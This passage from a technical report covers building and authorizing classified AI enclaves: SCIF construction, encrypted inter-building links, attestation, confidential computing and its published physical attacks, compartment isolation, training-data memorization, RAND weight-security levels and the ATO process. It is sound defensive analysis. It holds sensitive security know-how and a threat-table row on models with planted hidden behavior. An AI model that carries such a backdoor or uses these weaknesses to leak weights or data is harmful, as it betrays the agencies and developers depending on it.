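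Electricity raises a similar conflict. The specifications say that power "should" enter a SCIF at a single point, which leaves the accrediting official some discretion. Data center operators prefer to bring in two supplies by separate routes so that one accident can't cut both. If the TEMPEST authority wants filters on the power lines, the filters have to handle about 840 amps for the five racks at 480 volts, far more than filters for an office would.

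Weight is another problem in older halls, since many have raised floors and a full rack weighs more than a ton. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* recommends concrete slabs for very dense AI halls, with pipes and cables overhead.

### Who may build it

Workers who build a SCIF in the United States generally don't need clearances. The specifications recommend American companies that employ US citizens, though permanent residents may also do the work. The accrediting official can allow others with extra precautions. Lynch and Heup note that these projects normally don't need cleared guards or surveillance technicians to watch the builders.

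The rules are much stricter abroad. At most overseas sites outside diplomatic control, workers who close up and finish the walls need a Secret clearance, or a Top Secret one where the threat of technical spying is high. An American AI hall at an overseas base would therefore be harder to staff during construction than the same hall in Virginia.

At domestic sites, the shortage of cleared workers matters most after the hall opens, because every electrician and pipefitter who enters then needs a clearance or an escort. Builders also need barriers between their work and the live systems. A site that adds racks every few months will always have this problem, but it can reduce the later work by installing pipes, cable trays and electrical panels for future racks before accreditation. The specifications allow spare conduits through the wall if the builder fills and caps them.

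Experienced builders may also be scarce, because demand has grown quickly. According to the real estate firm JLL, SCIF projects in Virginia and Maryland grew from 298,000 square feet in 2021 to 1.58 million in 2025 (Roeder, 2026, *What are SCIFs and why is construction booming in Northern Virginia?*).

### Retrofit, new construction or modular units

Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation together usually take 12 to 24 months or longer. Stolley and colleagues put accreditation alone at 12 to 18 months. The estimates are compatible because accreditation starts during planning. Neither estimate is specific to AI halls, which may also have to wait for a larger grid connection.

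Bisnow reports that SCIF construction often costs more than $500 per square foot, and Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives $1,000 as the upper end. If the worked example's five racks and their supporting equipment needed 2,000 square feet, the secure room would cost between $1 million and $2 million. Power and cooling would add $7 million, assuming $10 million per megawatt.

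Delay can cost more than the building itself. At the commercial rates quoted earlier, the 360 GPUs cost $7 million to $16 million a year whether or not they are used, so an agency should time chip delivery to the accreditation date. It should also design the hall for a range of racks, because the best rack may change during construction.

| | Retrofit | New construction | Modular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
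| Main advantage | The site already has power, guards and perhaps accreditation | Designers can plan the slab, pipes and shielding together | A factory can build and test the room while crews prepare the site |
| Main difficulty | Too little power, and work that may close the hall | A long wait and a large initial cost | It still needs power, cooling, guards and accreditation |
| Evidence on cost | May exceed the cost of a rebuild, according to Stolley and colleagues | $500 to $1,000 per square foot before AI power and cooling | No public price found for a unit with AI racks |
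| Best suited to | A few dozen air-cooled servers, or two or three dense racks | A large site that will grow for years | A small enclave on an existing base |

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, reports that the Pentagon is planning about 50 portable rooms to give companies secure space. Nothing public suggests that these rooms will hold AI racks. The 2021 specifications warn that a prefabricated unit may not qualify without changes, even if its maker advertises that it meets SCIF standards.

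### Faults that appear late

Accrediting agencies do not appear to publish how often rooms fail inspection, or why, but one builder's advice offers some evidence. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) advises owners to allow time for a failed shielding test and repairs, and to coordinate the trades early so that their wall openings fit the shielding plan. If a cooling contractor adds even one pipe after the test, the owner may have to repeat the test.

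The specifications suggest other faults that are easy to miss until the final inspection:

- walls that stop at the false ceiling instead of continuing to the real one
- unsealed gaps around ducts and pipes
- vents larger than 96 square inches without steel bars, or without a hatch through which an inspector can see the bars
- another tenant's pipe or cable running through the room

Most of these problems are much cheaper to fix while the walls are open. Lynch and Heup say that the site security manager may photograph the work as it proceeds, so the accrediting official can later check what the finished walls cover.

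### Encrypted links between buildings

An agency that can't find enough power in one building may want to spread its racks over several. Agencies usually protect the link between two buildings with a pair of encryptors, like those used over SIPRNet, that the NSA has certified for classified traffic. Depending on the model, an encryptor handles from a few hundred megabits to about 100 gigabits per second in each direction. The government closely controls these devices and their keys, so sites need trained custodians.

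The NSA allows an alternative called Commercial Solutions for Classified. An agency encrypts the data twice, with two independent commercial products from an approved list, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The agency must follow an NSA design and register the system with the NSA. Commercial equipment is easier to buy and replace, but staff have to maintain two layers of encryption, and the slower one limits the speed of the link.

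Within one campus, a third option is a protected distribution system, which carries unencrypted classified data through cables in hardened or alarmed conduits. With optical fiber, it can run at full network speed. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the standard for these systems, and its standards bind every agency that owns or operates national security systems under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

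Almost any of these links is fast enough for inference. At about four bytes per token, the worked example's peak of 450,000 tokens a second is 14 megabits a second. A small encryptor could handle even ten times that, to allow for formatting and logins. Two buildings can each hold complete copies of the model and split the users. Copying 1,000 gigabytes of new weights between them would take 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, or a little over two hours at one gigabit a second.

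This works only if each request stays in one building. Some operators use one group of chips to read the input and another to write the answer, and pass the key-value cache between them. In the example, 50 requests a second with 8,000 input tokens each would produce 320 gigabits of cache a second, enough to fill more than three of the fastest encryptors. Splitting a single copy of the model between buildings would be far worse, because NVLink gives each GPU 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, 72 times what a 100-gigabit encryptor can carry.

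When a large model is trained across buildings, the encrypted link between them slows every step. In the standard method, each group of chips works on different text, then combines its corrections with those of every other group before the next step. For one trillion weights at two bytes each, a building would have to send 2,000 gigabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds through one 100-gigabit-per-second encryptor. The computation may take only a few seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time. Thirty-two encryptors in parallel would cut the exchange to five seconds but would be expensive.

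Researchers have developed methods that let each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, at some risk to model quality. If a step took 10 seconds and the sites exchanged corrections every 500 steps, a single encryptor would add about 3 percent to the training time. An agency that only wants to fine-tune a model can usually avoid training across sites, because low-rank adaptation of the model in this example would fit within one rack.

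## Protecting classified data, model weights and hardware

A guarded room and encrypted links keep outsiders away from the machines, but an enclave also has to guard against insiders and against faults already in the chips or the model when they arrive. The government fears that its documents will leak or that someone has tampered with the model, while the developer fears that someone will copy its weights. Neither fully trusts the other, but the documents and the weights have to be on the same machines.

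| Threat | Who loses | Does an air gap stop it? | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state breaks in over the internet | Both | Mostly, though malware can still arrive in imported files | Scanning of imports, patches |
| A cleared insider copies documents | Government | No | Need-to-know checks, logs, control of portable drives |
| A cleared insider copies the weights | Developer | No, but the thief has to carry them out | Encrypted weights, shared control of the key |
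| The government copies or studies the weights without permission | Developer | No | Contract, confidential computing |
| The developer's or cloud company's staff read users' questions | Government | Only if the staff are off site | Confidential computing, logs |
| Someone alters a board or its firmware before delivery | Both | No, though stolen data is harder to send out | Custody, signed firmware, attestation |
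| Someone plants hidden behavior in the model during training | Government | No, because the government imports the model deliberately | Testing, limits on what the model may do |
| Users in one compartment reach another's data | Government | No | Separate servers, memory clearing, search filters |

Air gaps have a mixed record. In 2008, malware from an infected flash drive spread to the US military's classified networks. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst with a clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats hostile states and skilled insiders as the attackers AI data centers have to plan for.

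Weights are much larger than documents, which makes them slower to steal. At its peak, the enclave in the worked example sends out about 200 kilobytes of answers a second (50 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token). If the site physically limited its outgoing line to that rate, sending out the 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take 58 days, even with no other traffic. But an insider could copy them in 17 minutes to a portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second.

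### Custody of chips and boards

Several companies handle an accelerator before it reaches an enclave. SecurityWeek reported that researchers who attacked protected servers in 2025 thought an attacker could realistically tamper with memory modules in the factory or in transit.

The chain of custody can start with the order. An agency can buy from the manufacturer or an authorized reseller without revealing which site the machines are for, so an attacker won't know which crate to open. The supplier seals the crates and sends the serial numbers separately. When the crates arrive, cleared staff check the seals and serial numbers, open the machines and compare each board with photographs of a known good one. A GB300 rack has 18 compute trays, so the five racks in the example have 90. If each tray takes an hour, two teams would need a little over a week.

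Inspection can reveal an added part, but not a change inside a chip. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the think tank IAPS lists hardware supply chain security among the defenses that remain underfunded and asks governments to pay for the research.

### Signed firmware and the root of trust

Firmware runs inside a chip, beneath the operating system. An attacker who replaced it could control the machine without the operating system's security tools detecting anything wrong.

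Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how Nvidia's H100, the generation before Blackwell, prevents this. Nvidia has published few details, so they intercepted traffic between the driver and the GPU and compared it with Nvidia's patents. The GPU first runs code fixed in read-only memory at the factory. That code checks Nvidia's digital signature on the firmware of a small security processor, and on some boards a separate controller checks it too. The security processor then checks the first code for the GPU's control processor, which checks the rest before running it.

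Nothing checks the first step in this chain, so engineers put it in hardware that nobody can rewrite and call it the root of trust. According to Google Cloud, the root of trust in Google's data centers is a custom chip called Titan.

A valid signature proves only that Nvidia issued the firmware. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the site needs its own list of acceptable versions and a way to check which version each chip is running.

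### Attestation with no internet connection

Attestation is a signed report from the chip about its firmware and settings. The factory burns a unique secret key into each Nvidia GPU. The GPU derives a second key from that key and measurements of its firmware, then uses the second key to sign the report. The report's 64 records contain hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the measured code changes. A program called a verifier compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values and rejects the GPU if they don't match.

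The verifier that Gu and colleagues studied connects to two Nvidia services over the internet. It uses one to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates behind the signature, and it downloads the reference values from the other. An enclave can't reach either service, so staff have to carry in signed copies of the revocation data and reference values.

Reference values are easier to keep current than revocation data, because the site needs new ones only when it changes a driver or firmware version, whereas Nvidia could revoke a certificate on any day. If staff import revocation data once a month, the enclave may keep trusting a compromised GPU for up to a month. The site must also protect the verifier's copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because anyone who replaced it could make a fake GPU pass verification.

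This process identifies the chip and its software but provides no information about the model. Research such as *PAL*M* (2026) aims to extend attestation to the model's properties.

### How Nvidia protects data in use

Encrypting data on disks and network cables doesn't protect it while a processor is working on it. An administrator who controls a server's operating system can normally read everything in its memory, including users' questions and the model's weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the administrator from reading that memory.

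On the host processor, Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV. In both, the processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a complete computer in software, with a key that the administrator can't obtain.

In confidential mode, an Nvidia GPU joins this protected area. The virtual machine and the GPU establish a shared secret and derive dozens of keys from it. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in memory that both can access. The GPU fetches it, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of that region and hides most of the GPU's controls. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's control registers from the host, 7.94 percent returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, and 0.02 percent did with it on. They asked Nvidia to explain what those remaining 1,042 registers do.

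The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or protect the NVLink connections between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but it is less clear whether it also encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that it does, but was written without access to a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which was written with access to one, also describes the data in GPU memory as encrypted, but does not list GPU memory among the places where encryption adds time. An agency that depends on this feature should get a written answer from Nvidia. Even unencrypted GPU memory is hard to read physically, because it is inside the same package as the processor and trying to open the package would probably destroy the chip.

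The protection can have little effect on inference throughput. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on one eight-GPU B200 server with the protection on and off. With it on, inference throughput fell by about 1 to 3 percent and training throughput by 10 to 13 percent. Standard serving software that they had not adapted lost 30 to 40 percent, because it sends many small commands to the GPU and waits for the results, and every command takes longer in confidential mode. If B300 servers behaved the same way, the worked example's peak would require 49 servers without protection, 50 with a 3 percent loss and 75 with a 35 percent loss.

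The GB300 rack in the example may not offer this protection. Nvidia's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the host, and the published tests use Intel or AMD hosts. The rack's host is Arm-based, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that no production hardware for Arm's equivalent technology was available as of September 2026. A developer that insists on confidential computing could lead an agency to choose eight-GPU servers with Intel or AMD hosts instead.

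Gu and colleagues also found some leaks in the H100's protection. The host could see when certain commands ran, though not their contents, and could estimate the size of some transfers from how long they took. The researchers reported these problems to Nvidia. They could not fully examine the path that CUDA uses for most of a model's data, because that software is closed-source.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for cleared staff to find out why a model has slowed down. Nvidia disables detailed performance tracing in this mode so that the tracing tools can't leak protected memory.

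### Who controls the protected software

Confidential computing locks out the server's administrator, but someone still has to supply the software inside the virtual machine. A developer with sole control of that software could read classified questions, and if the government had sole control, its staff could copy the weights.

A way out is for both sides to inspect one fixed version and agree that only this version may run. Attestation can then show that the server is running it. The key to the weights could be released in these steps:

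1. The developer encrypts the weights before delivery and sends the key separately.
2. The site stores the key in a local hardware security module.
3. A server starts the approved virtual machine, and its processor and GPUs produce attestation reports.
4. A verifier inside the enclave checks the reports.
5. The security module releases the key to that virtual machine only.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs over the encrypted connection.

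The security module is in the government's building, so the developer has to worry about who can change its rules. The module could require two people to approve any change, one from the government and one from the developer. A key that expired unless the developer renewed it would be safer for the developer, but it would also let the developer shut the model down. The Pentagon is unlikely to accept that after its dispute with Anthropic.

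This kind of arrangement is still developing. The program for a July 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST (2026) included a talk by Hewlett Packard Enterprise staff on attestation among several parties. US agencies have not said publicly whether any classified site releases keys this way.

### What Google's TPU 8tx adds

Google announced the TPU 8tx on November 9, 2026. It combines TPU 8t silicon with AMD hosts and the Boardfly network. TechRadar, citing the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, reports that each chip has 216 gigabytes of memory, so the example's weights alone would need five chips.

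AMD's SEV protects the virtual machine on the host, then checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting the TPU access protected memory. According to AMD, questions, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, while hardware isolation protects them while the TPU processes them. This wording suggests that data in the TPU's own memory is isolated but not encrypted.

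Google hasn't explained why it didn't choose Axion, its own processor. TechRadar points out that all of Google's supported confidential virtual machines run on AMD or Intel processors, and that Google's security experts had already reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor. Building the same trust in Axion would have taken longer.

*AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that AMD calls the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Google had already protected TPUs for its own service, Private AI Compute. Google's paper on the service describes TPUs, from the sixth generation on, that run only attested software and give administrators no access to that software. The 8tx would offer customers similar protection.

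Google claims a "near-zero performance penalty" for the 8tx. This is plausible because well-configured Nvidia GPUs lose only 1 to 3 percent, but the Nvidia tests also show that the penalty depends heavily on the serving software. Google gave no specifications, prices or shipping dates at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. According to Google's documentation in mid-November, customers still could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

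Selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centers. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argued that the technology reduces the risk of on-site operators reaching sensitive data, even in a building Google doesn't control. That depends on how well AMD's protection resists attacks by someone with physical access to the server.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

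Researchers have repeatedly broken this protection with cheap equipment and physical access. In 2025 two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October of that year a third, TEE.fail, worked on current memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems, in some cases from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). Some of these were attestation keys, which let an attacker forge a report that a machine is safe. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the host's, so the researchers could also make unprotected AI work appear protected.

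*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack on Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine once, briefly, and can then work entirely through software. On Intel's system, the researchers could forge attestation evidence. One of the researchers works for Google.

Fabricked, an attack that researchers presented at a 2026 security conference, gave a malicious host full access to the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware. It did not need physical access. The 8tx relies on AMD's technology, so an agency considering it should ask which of these attacks still work on its hosts.

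The chipmakers mostly replied that they never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research did not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, records that the company issued updates for a different flaw that required physical access, although it considered that flaw outside its threat model too. Sakurai expects no robust fix for the 2025 attacks soon, because one would require changing the processor's memory encryption hardware.

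These attacks are a smaller problem for the government than for the developer. A foreign spy would have to pass guards and alarms to reach a server in an enclave, or tamper with it before delivery, but the government's own technicians can open it whenever they like. If an agency as a whole decided to take the weights, confidential computing would probably not stop it, and the developer would have to rely on its contract and the courts. The technology is more useful against a single dishonest administrator, especially if the site never lets anyone open a server alone.

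Sakurai proposes a partial remedy in which the organization that runs a site signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks this certificate along with the usual attestation report. A developer could then release its key only to machines that the agency had registered, so a thief who stole the encrypted weights could not get the key for an unregistered machine. The check takes a few milliseconds. It relies on the organization to guard its own machines, so it does not protect against an agency that breaks its agreement with the developer.

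### Compartments that share a cluster

Giving each compartment its own servers is the safest arrangement, but it leaves chips idle. If compartments share servers, operators need to be careful about what data one job leaves behind for the next.

When a job ends, the accelerator's memory may still contain the weights, the key-value cache with users' conversations, and intermediate results. This data stays there until something overwrites it or the chip loses power. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, one program could read data that another had left in a small on-chip memory. Its researchers used this flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. They did not find it in Nvidia's GPUs.

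In confidential mode, an Nvidia GPU can reset itself, delete its session keys and wipe its memory before the host can see that memory again. The wipe should take well under a second, since a B300 can write its entire memory that fast. Reloading the model takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers of about 10 gigabytes a second into each protected GPU. At that rate, a 1,000-gigabyte model spread over eight GPUs would load in about 13 seconds if the disks were fast enough. A site could therefore move a server from one compartment to another several times a day and lose almost no capacity.

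Resetting the GPU does not clear the server's disks or the small non-volatile memory chips on the boards. Servers that move between compartments should either have no local disks or have encrypted disks whose key the site destroys at each move.

Letting two compartments use one server at the same time is much riskier. *PAGE404* (2026) reports a way to break the isolation between users of a GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that even separate GPUs can leak information to each other if they share a host. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) covers an attack that got past a workstation GPU's error correction and took over the whole computer. The A6000 uses a different type of memory from the GPUs in the worked example, so the attack may not work on them. But new attacks on shared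 GPUs appear often enough that compartments should share a cluster only by taking turns on whole servers.

The serving software can also leak information about one compartment's questions to another. When a server reuses its cache for a question that starts with the same text as an earlier one, the answer arrives sooner. A user could guess at another compartment's questions and learn from the response time whether a guess was right. Each compartment needs its own cache, even if the server has to repeat some work.

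Document search can also use either a shared index or separate ones. In *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026), Ron Wilcom, the director of innovation at Clarity Business Solutions, recommends a single index with strict filters because splitting the documents into separate stores loses context and complicates operations. This makes sense for ordinary need-to-know groups, whose members change often. A separate index is worth the inconvenience for a special access program, because one wrong filter setting in a shared index could reveal that the program exists.

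### Why tuned weights become classified

Answering questions on SIPRNet does not change a model's weights, although staff must treat the drives that hold them as Secret. Fine-tuning the model on Secret documents, however, produces new weights that may contain parts of those documents.

Research on commercial models shows a real risk that models will reveal their training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, published in 2021 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined 1,800 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-2 that were suspected of being memorized. It confirmed that 604 reproduced training text, including people's names and contact details. Some of that text had appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200, although OpenAI had trained it to act as an assistant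 and not to recite its sources.

Fine-tuning may make memorization worse, because it often trains a model on a small set of documents several times, and models memorize repeated text more readily. Failing to extract a secret doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it, since someone may later find a better method, as happened with ChatGPT.

Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who restates classified information in a new form to carry over its classification. The order does not mention model weights, but a cautious reading would give tuned weights the highest classification found in their training documents, along with every compartment those documents belong to. Under that reading, a model tuned on documents from five compartments could serve only people briefed into all five.

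Low-rank adaptation makes this easier to manage because everything the model learns during fine-tuning goes into a small separate file called an adapter. The site can keep one adapter per compartment and load the right one for each group of users. If the developer withdraws or replaces its model, the agency can delete the original and keep the adapter, although an adapter rarely works with a different model.

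Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one training document. Its strictest form applies to any two sets of training documents, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one document. For every set *S* of possible models, the probability that training on *D* produces a model in *S* must be at most e^ε times the probability that training on *D′* does. With ε = 1, one document can change any such probability by a factor of at most about 2.7.

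The guarantee is much weaker for a secret that appears in many documents, as important secrets are likely to. For *k* documents the factor is e^(*k*ε), so at ε = 1 a secret in ten documents has a limit of about 22,000, which gives little protection. The added noise also makes the model less accurate. Differential privacy may reduce leaks inside an enclave, but it is a poor reason to move tuned weights to a lower classification.

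### RAND's five security levels

The rules in earlier sections protect the government's secrets. The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a research institute that often works for the US military. It grades defenses by the attackers they could probably stop. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights.

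| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

Most later work concerns SL5. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people who wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The group has since grown to more than 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This first version focuses on facilities, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare.

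In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a design for SL5 sites that only run models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts. It uses data diodes, which physically limit data to flowing in one direction, and mathematical proofs that the protocols between the parts behave as intended.

The government is also working on standards. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) compares AI data centers' defenses with the threats and gives basic recommendations. NIST's July workshop included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the government's center for AI standards. None of this is yet binding on a classified enclave.

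### How far a classified site meets SL5

A classified site already has much of what SL5 requires. The standard's chapter on buildings, *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, borrows from the rules for SCIFs. The site's air gap, clearances and protection against emissions also help it meet the standard, and few commercial data centers have any of them.

But classified rules were written for documents, and they leave several gaps in protecting model weights. The largest is that the ordinary rules for classified networks don't require a physical limit on bandwidth out of the area holding the weights. The SL5 standard calls for this limit so that the weights can't be sent out even if every other defense fails. Without it, an encryptor fast enough to copy new weights between buildings in 80 seconds could send them to a thief just as quickly.

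Keeping multiple copies of the weights also makes them harder to protect. The standard is meant to keep weights within a single facility, but the government wants the same model on SIPRNet, on JWICS and in special access programs. Classification rules do little to stop people from copying the weights to higher levels, and each new enclave adds administrators who could copy them.

Need-to-know rules do little to protect model weights, because the administrator who maintains the servers has a legitimate reason to handle them. The servers also read the entire file every time the model starts, so an auditor looking for unusual access to documents would not notice one more copy. The site needs separate alerts for when any program other than the approved serving software opens the weights.

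Users could also copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. If the users have the right clearances, doing this inside an enclave breaks no secrecy rule. The developer would need to forbid it by contract and have logs that could be used to detect it.

No one appears to have publicly assessed a classified AI system against RAND's scale. A well-run enclave probably protects weights better than SL3 requires, but the bandwidth and the number of copies make SL5 unlikely. The enclave's security level also matters less than it seems to, because a hostile state needs only one copy of the weights. It could probably steal one more easily from the commercial data centers where the developer keeps the same weights to serve customers over the internet.

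## Obtaining authorization to operate

Encryption, memory wiping and separate servers reduce the risks of a classified AI system, but some risk always remains. Before real data enters the system, a government official must accept that risk by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). This authorizing official, usually a senior officer or executive, is accountable for the decision.

The Defense Department uses the Risk Management Framework to make that decision for all its systems, including AI. The department last reissued the governing rule, DoD Instruction 8510.01, in July 2022.

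### The steps and their documents

| Step | Who acts | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The agency, which names a system owner and an authorizing official | A record of roles, types of data and the system's boundary |
| Categorize | The system owner and the owners of the data | Ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Select | The system owner and security engineers, with the authorizing official's approval | A security plan that lists the required controls |
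| Implement | Engineers and administrators | Working controls and an updated plan that describes them |
| Assess | A security control assessor who did not build the system | An assessment report and a list of weaknesses to fix |
| Authorize | The authorizing official | An ATO, an ATO with conditions, or a refusal |
| Monitor | The system's security staff | Scan results, annual reviews and an updated list of weaknesses |

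Step numbers differ between documents. The earlier, 2014 edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8510.01* starts with categorization as step 1. A draft Air Force procedure, AFLCMC's *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, follows the same numbering, with assessment as step 4 and authorization as step 5. NIST later added a preparation step before categorization.

To categorize a system, the owner follows CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems. The owner gives separate ratings of low, moderate or high to the harm that would follow if information leaked (confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity), or if the system stopped working (availability). The enclave in the worked example would probably rate high for confidentiality but only moderate for availability, because analysts could still read the reports themselves during an outage. A model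 that helped select targets would also need a high rating for integrity.

The ratings determine a starting list of controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of more than a thousand security requirements and refinements. Control SI-7, for example, requires a way to detect unauthorized changes to software and firmware, and AU-6 requires staff to review logs. Classified systems need additional controls beyond the starting list.

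The owner can then adjust the list, which security staff call tailoring. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to tailor the list for AI. The owner must record every departure from the list in the security plan, and a team cannot use tailoring to skip steps.

The assessor reads the plan, interviews staff and tests the machines. If a scan finds a high or critical weakness, administrators fix it, and the AI team then tests the model again in case the fix has changed how it runs. Administrators record any weakness they can't fix in time in a plan of action and milestones, with a date for each repair. The authorizing official can either accept these weaknesses with a written justification or refuse to approve the system.

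An ordinary ATO commonly lasts up to three years. A system that lacks adequate evidence can get only an ATO with conditions, which limits its use until the team fills the gaps. An interim authorization to test lets a team run new machines for a short time, normally without real data. The system also needs permission to connect to its network, which DISA grants for SIPRNet and the Defense Intelligence Agency grants for JWICS.

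### Cloud services need two approvals

DISA examines each Secret cloud service, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, once against its Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide and issues a provisional authorization, so that agencies don't each repeat the same tests on the same machines. DISA has updated the guide since the January 2025 edition. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, cites a December 10, 2025 release of the guide.

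For unclassified services, DISA can build on FedRAMP, the government-wide program for approving commercial clouds. According to the Department of Defense guide, a FedRAMP authorization alone is enough for IL2. IL4 requires additional military controls, and higher levels require still more.

Even after a service receives a provisional authorization, an agency can't load its documents until its own authorizing official issues an ATO for its use of the service. The official relies on DISA's findings for the parts that the provider controls, such as disk encryption. The agency has to provide evidence about its own users, search filters, settings and connections, because DISA can't foresee an agency's mistakes, such as giving thousands of people administrator accounts.

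An agency that buys its own racks has no provisional authorization to rely on. The guide directs it to take the hardware through the full framework, including the controls that a cloud company would otherwise handle. This is another reason for a small agency to prefer an existing cloud region.

### Intelligence and special access systems

Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008, governs systems that hold sensitive compartmented information. The head of each intelligence agency is responsible for the agency's systems and appoints its authorizing officials. These officials use the same catalog of controls and broadly the same steps as the Defense Department, so much of the evidence from a SIPRNet approval can be reused on JWICS. However, a Defense Department official's signature does not authorize a system that belongs to an intelligence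 agency.

Special access programs have a third set of instructions, the Joint Special Access Program Implementation Guide, so a developer may have to support three approval processes for the same model. The Department of Defense guide gives little help with the differences, only directing teams whose systems handle compartmented information to follow existing Defense Department and intelligence policies.

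Recent reforms have not merged these routes. The September 2026 instruction applies to special access programs but leaves the Director of National Intelligence's authority over intelligence systems unchanged.

### The reform that began in 2025

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the framework. The department said the framework was "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and had slowed the delivery of secure systems. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of assessments.

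Breaking Defense reported that the department described the change as a move away from "snapshot in time" assessments. A system assessed that way may have every patch installed when it is checked in March, but have a dozen known flaws by June and still have a valid ATO.

The old rules still appear to be in force. In July 2026, the Pentagon chief information officer's policy list, the Department of War's *Library*, still included Instruction 8510.01 and had no document for the new construct. In August, the Pentagon AI office's website, AI.mil, also directed users to 8510.01. Some of the chief information officer's memos can be read only with a military smart card, so the department may have issued instructions that outsiders can't see.

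The September 2026 instruction leaves the question open because it refers only to "risk management processes" and names neither the framework nor the construct. A team starting now can expect to produce the documents in the table above, perhaps under new phase names.

The instruction does change the evidence that teams need. All software on the department's networks must have machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how its makers built it and how secure it is. This evidence includes a software bill of materials, which lists every component so that staff can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The definition of software includes firmware, so chipmakers' firmware will need such evidence too.

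The department also offers a continuous ATO, which lets a team with good enough monitoring, defenses and development processes release updates without a new approval each time. This would suit AI services, whose models and serving software change every few months. But according to the 2025 guide, officials had not yet defined how an AI system could qualify.

### Inheritance and reciprocity

Inheritance and reciprocity reduce repeated work. A system inherits a control when it relies on one that someone else operates. For example, the enclave's servers inherit the protection of the building's guards and alarms, and a model inherits the servers' login and logging controls. Reciprocity means that an authorizing official accepts another organization's existing assessment instead of ordering a new one.

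Inheritance works well when the boundary is clear, but a team still has to confirm that an inherited control covers its system. For example, a central log doesn't help if nobody has configured the new servers to send records to it.

Reciprocity has been official policy for more than a decade. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8500.01* (2014) requires system owners to make their security documents available to officials elsewhere. But a later department memo, written while the 2014 edition of *DoDI 8510.01* was in force, said that components "frequently do not evaluate the body of evidence" from other components.

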